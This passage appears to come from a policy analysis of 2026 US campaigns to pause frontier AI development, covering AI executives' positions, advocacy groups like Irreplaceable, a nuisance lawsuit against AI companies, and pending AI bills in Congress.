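Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress for laws on risk assessment, testing, permanent outside evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Yet he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

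One of Amodei's reasons against a pause is that authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that this is an objection to an American pause without a Chinese one, and asks Amodei whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would also count against that pause.

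Agreement among the heads of companies therefore keeps the danger in the news but supports a milder remedy than a pause. Members of Congress similarly weakened the freeze by turning it into a nonbinding resolution. Agreement may also get less coverage than conflict. Reporters had a dramatic story when insiders broke with their employers or Zuckerberg broke with his competitors, and they have less of one when most executives endorse evaluators.

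Its effect on policy is equally hard to isolate. By early December Congress had still passed no limit on training. But President Trump had opposed binding rules throughout, so this shows only that the executives' support was not enough to overcome his opposition.

### Campaigners who plan for years

Organisations are the most plausible means of sustaining attention after news coverage fades, because their staff keep working on the issue. The Future of Life Institute spent 8 million dollars in March 2026, months before the break-in, on advertising aimed at voters in five states, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. Comparing similar places that did and did not see the advertisements might show whether they affected the elections in Michigan, where both Lawrence and El-Sayed won.

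Irreplaceable, which started on 28 August, is the group that has borrowed most openly from the nuclear freeze. Veterans of climate campaigns help run it. It called a national walkout for 20 October, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including a nurses' union, the Women's March and a consumer group. In the week of Amodei's essay, the group launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least a million dollars.

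In November its education fund and three other groups also asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models, arguing that the companies were causing a public nuisance by knowingly building dangerous systems. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* names the Alliance for Secure AI among the plaintiffs. Two months earlier that group had declined to endorse the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar and had asked for something more measured. Baumgartner and Jones would see the lawsuit as an attempt to move an issue away from the people who control it. A judge can rule without Trump's signature, and a case can produce news for years.

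Critics doubt that the movement comes from ordinary people. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable pays organisers 2,000 dollars a week, does not disclose its donors and has a strategist who also works for the Center for AI Safety. Protos is hostile to the group, but it is fair to ask who funds it. Most large campaigns employ people, and the payments tell us little about whether the students who walk out are sincere. But because organisers are paid, the number of planned protests reflects the budget as well as public feeling, so attendance would be better evidence of interest.

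Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* runs until 2030. The group wants to build its base in 2026, form a coalition in 2027, press every candidate in 2028 and get a federal law passed in the first hundred days of the next president's term. By then, more than two years will have passed since Coxon resigned. If attention halves every 4.5 weeks, September's surge would no longer be measurable, so the plan depends on new events or on problems that people notice every day.

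Irreplaceable has chosen the second course. Its plan opens with anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children, and mentions catastrophic risk only later. This follows from the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about jobs and children did best. It also avoids one of Downs's conditions, because a problem that appears on monthly bills affects more than a minority, and people notice it without reminders from journalists. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by NDTV, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers.

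The drawback is that people may get what they want without a pause. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permits and direct the energy regulator to protect customers from the costs of data centres. If it works, people angry about their electricity bills will have less reason to support a freeze. Restrictions on new data centres also may not slow frontier development soon. Praveen Agrawal, who runs the Indian operations of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV that capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028.

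### Whether a bill is ready

In Kingdon's account, a finished proposal matters as much as public interest. The 2023 open letter had no bill behind it. By November 2026 Congress had several AI bills, but most would not stop development. The FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend one company's work during an imminent danger, had eleven co-sponsors from both parties. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was reportedly planning a bill to block self-improving models until federal safeguards were in place. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether to create a Senate committee for AI, and without one the subject has to share time in committees that also deal with banks, trade and crime.

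Sanders and Casar had their bill ready in September, two weeks after Coxon's warning and in the middle of the alarm, but it went to committee and did not gain a majority. Because the Republican leadership was unwilling, this doesn't refute Kingdon, but it does count against the idea that campaigners lacked only a concrete text.

Wiblin wants people to draft good laws now for use after the next shock, when he expects 10 or 100 times more support for action, an angrier public, and the slogan "ban superintelligence." The freeze suggests that a simple slogan can hold a large coalition together, but also that legislators will decide what the slogan means, and that their version may be weak if nobody has prepared a stronger one.

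Phil Aroneanu, Irreplaceable's executive director, would put the pause before the laws. He argues that Congress moves slowly and that a pause would give it time to write good ones. That is reasonable for the later laws, but unless a court imposes the pause, Congress would first have to pass the pause itself, with a threshold, a condition for ending it and enough votes to override a veto.
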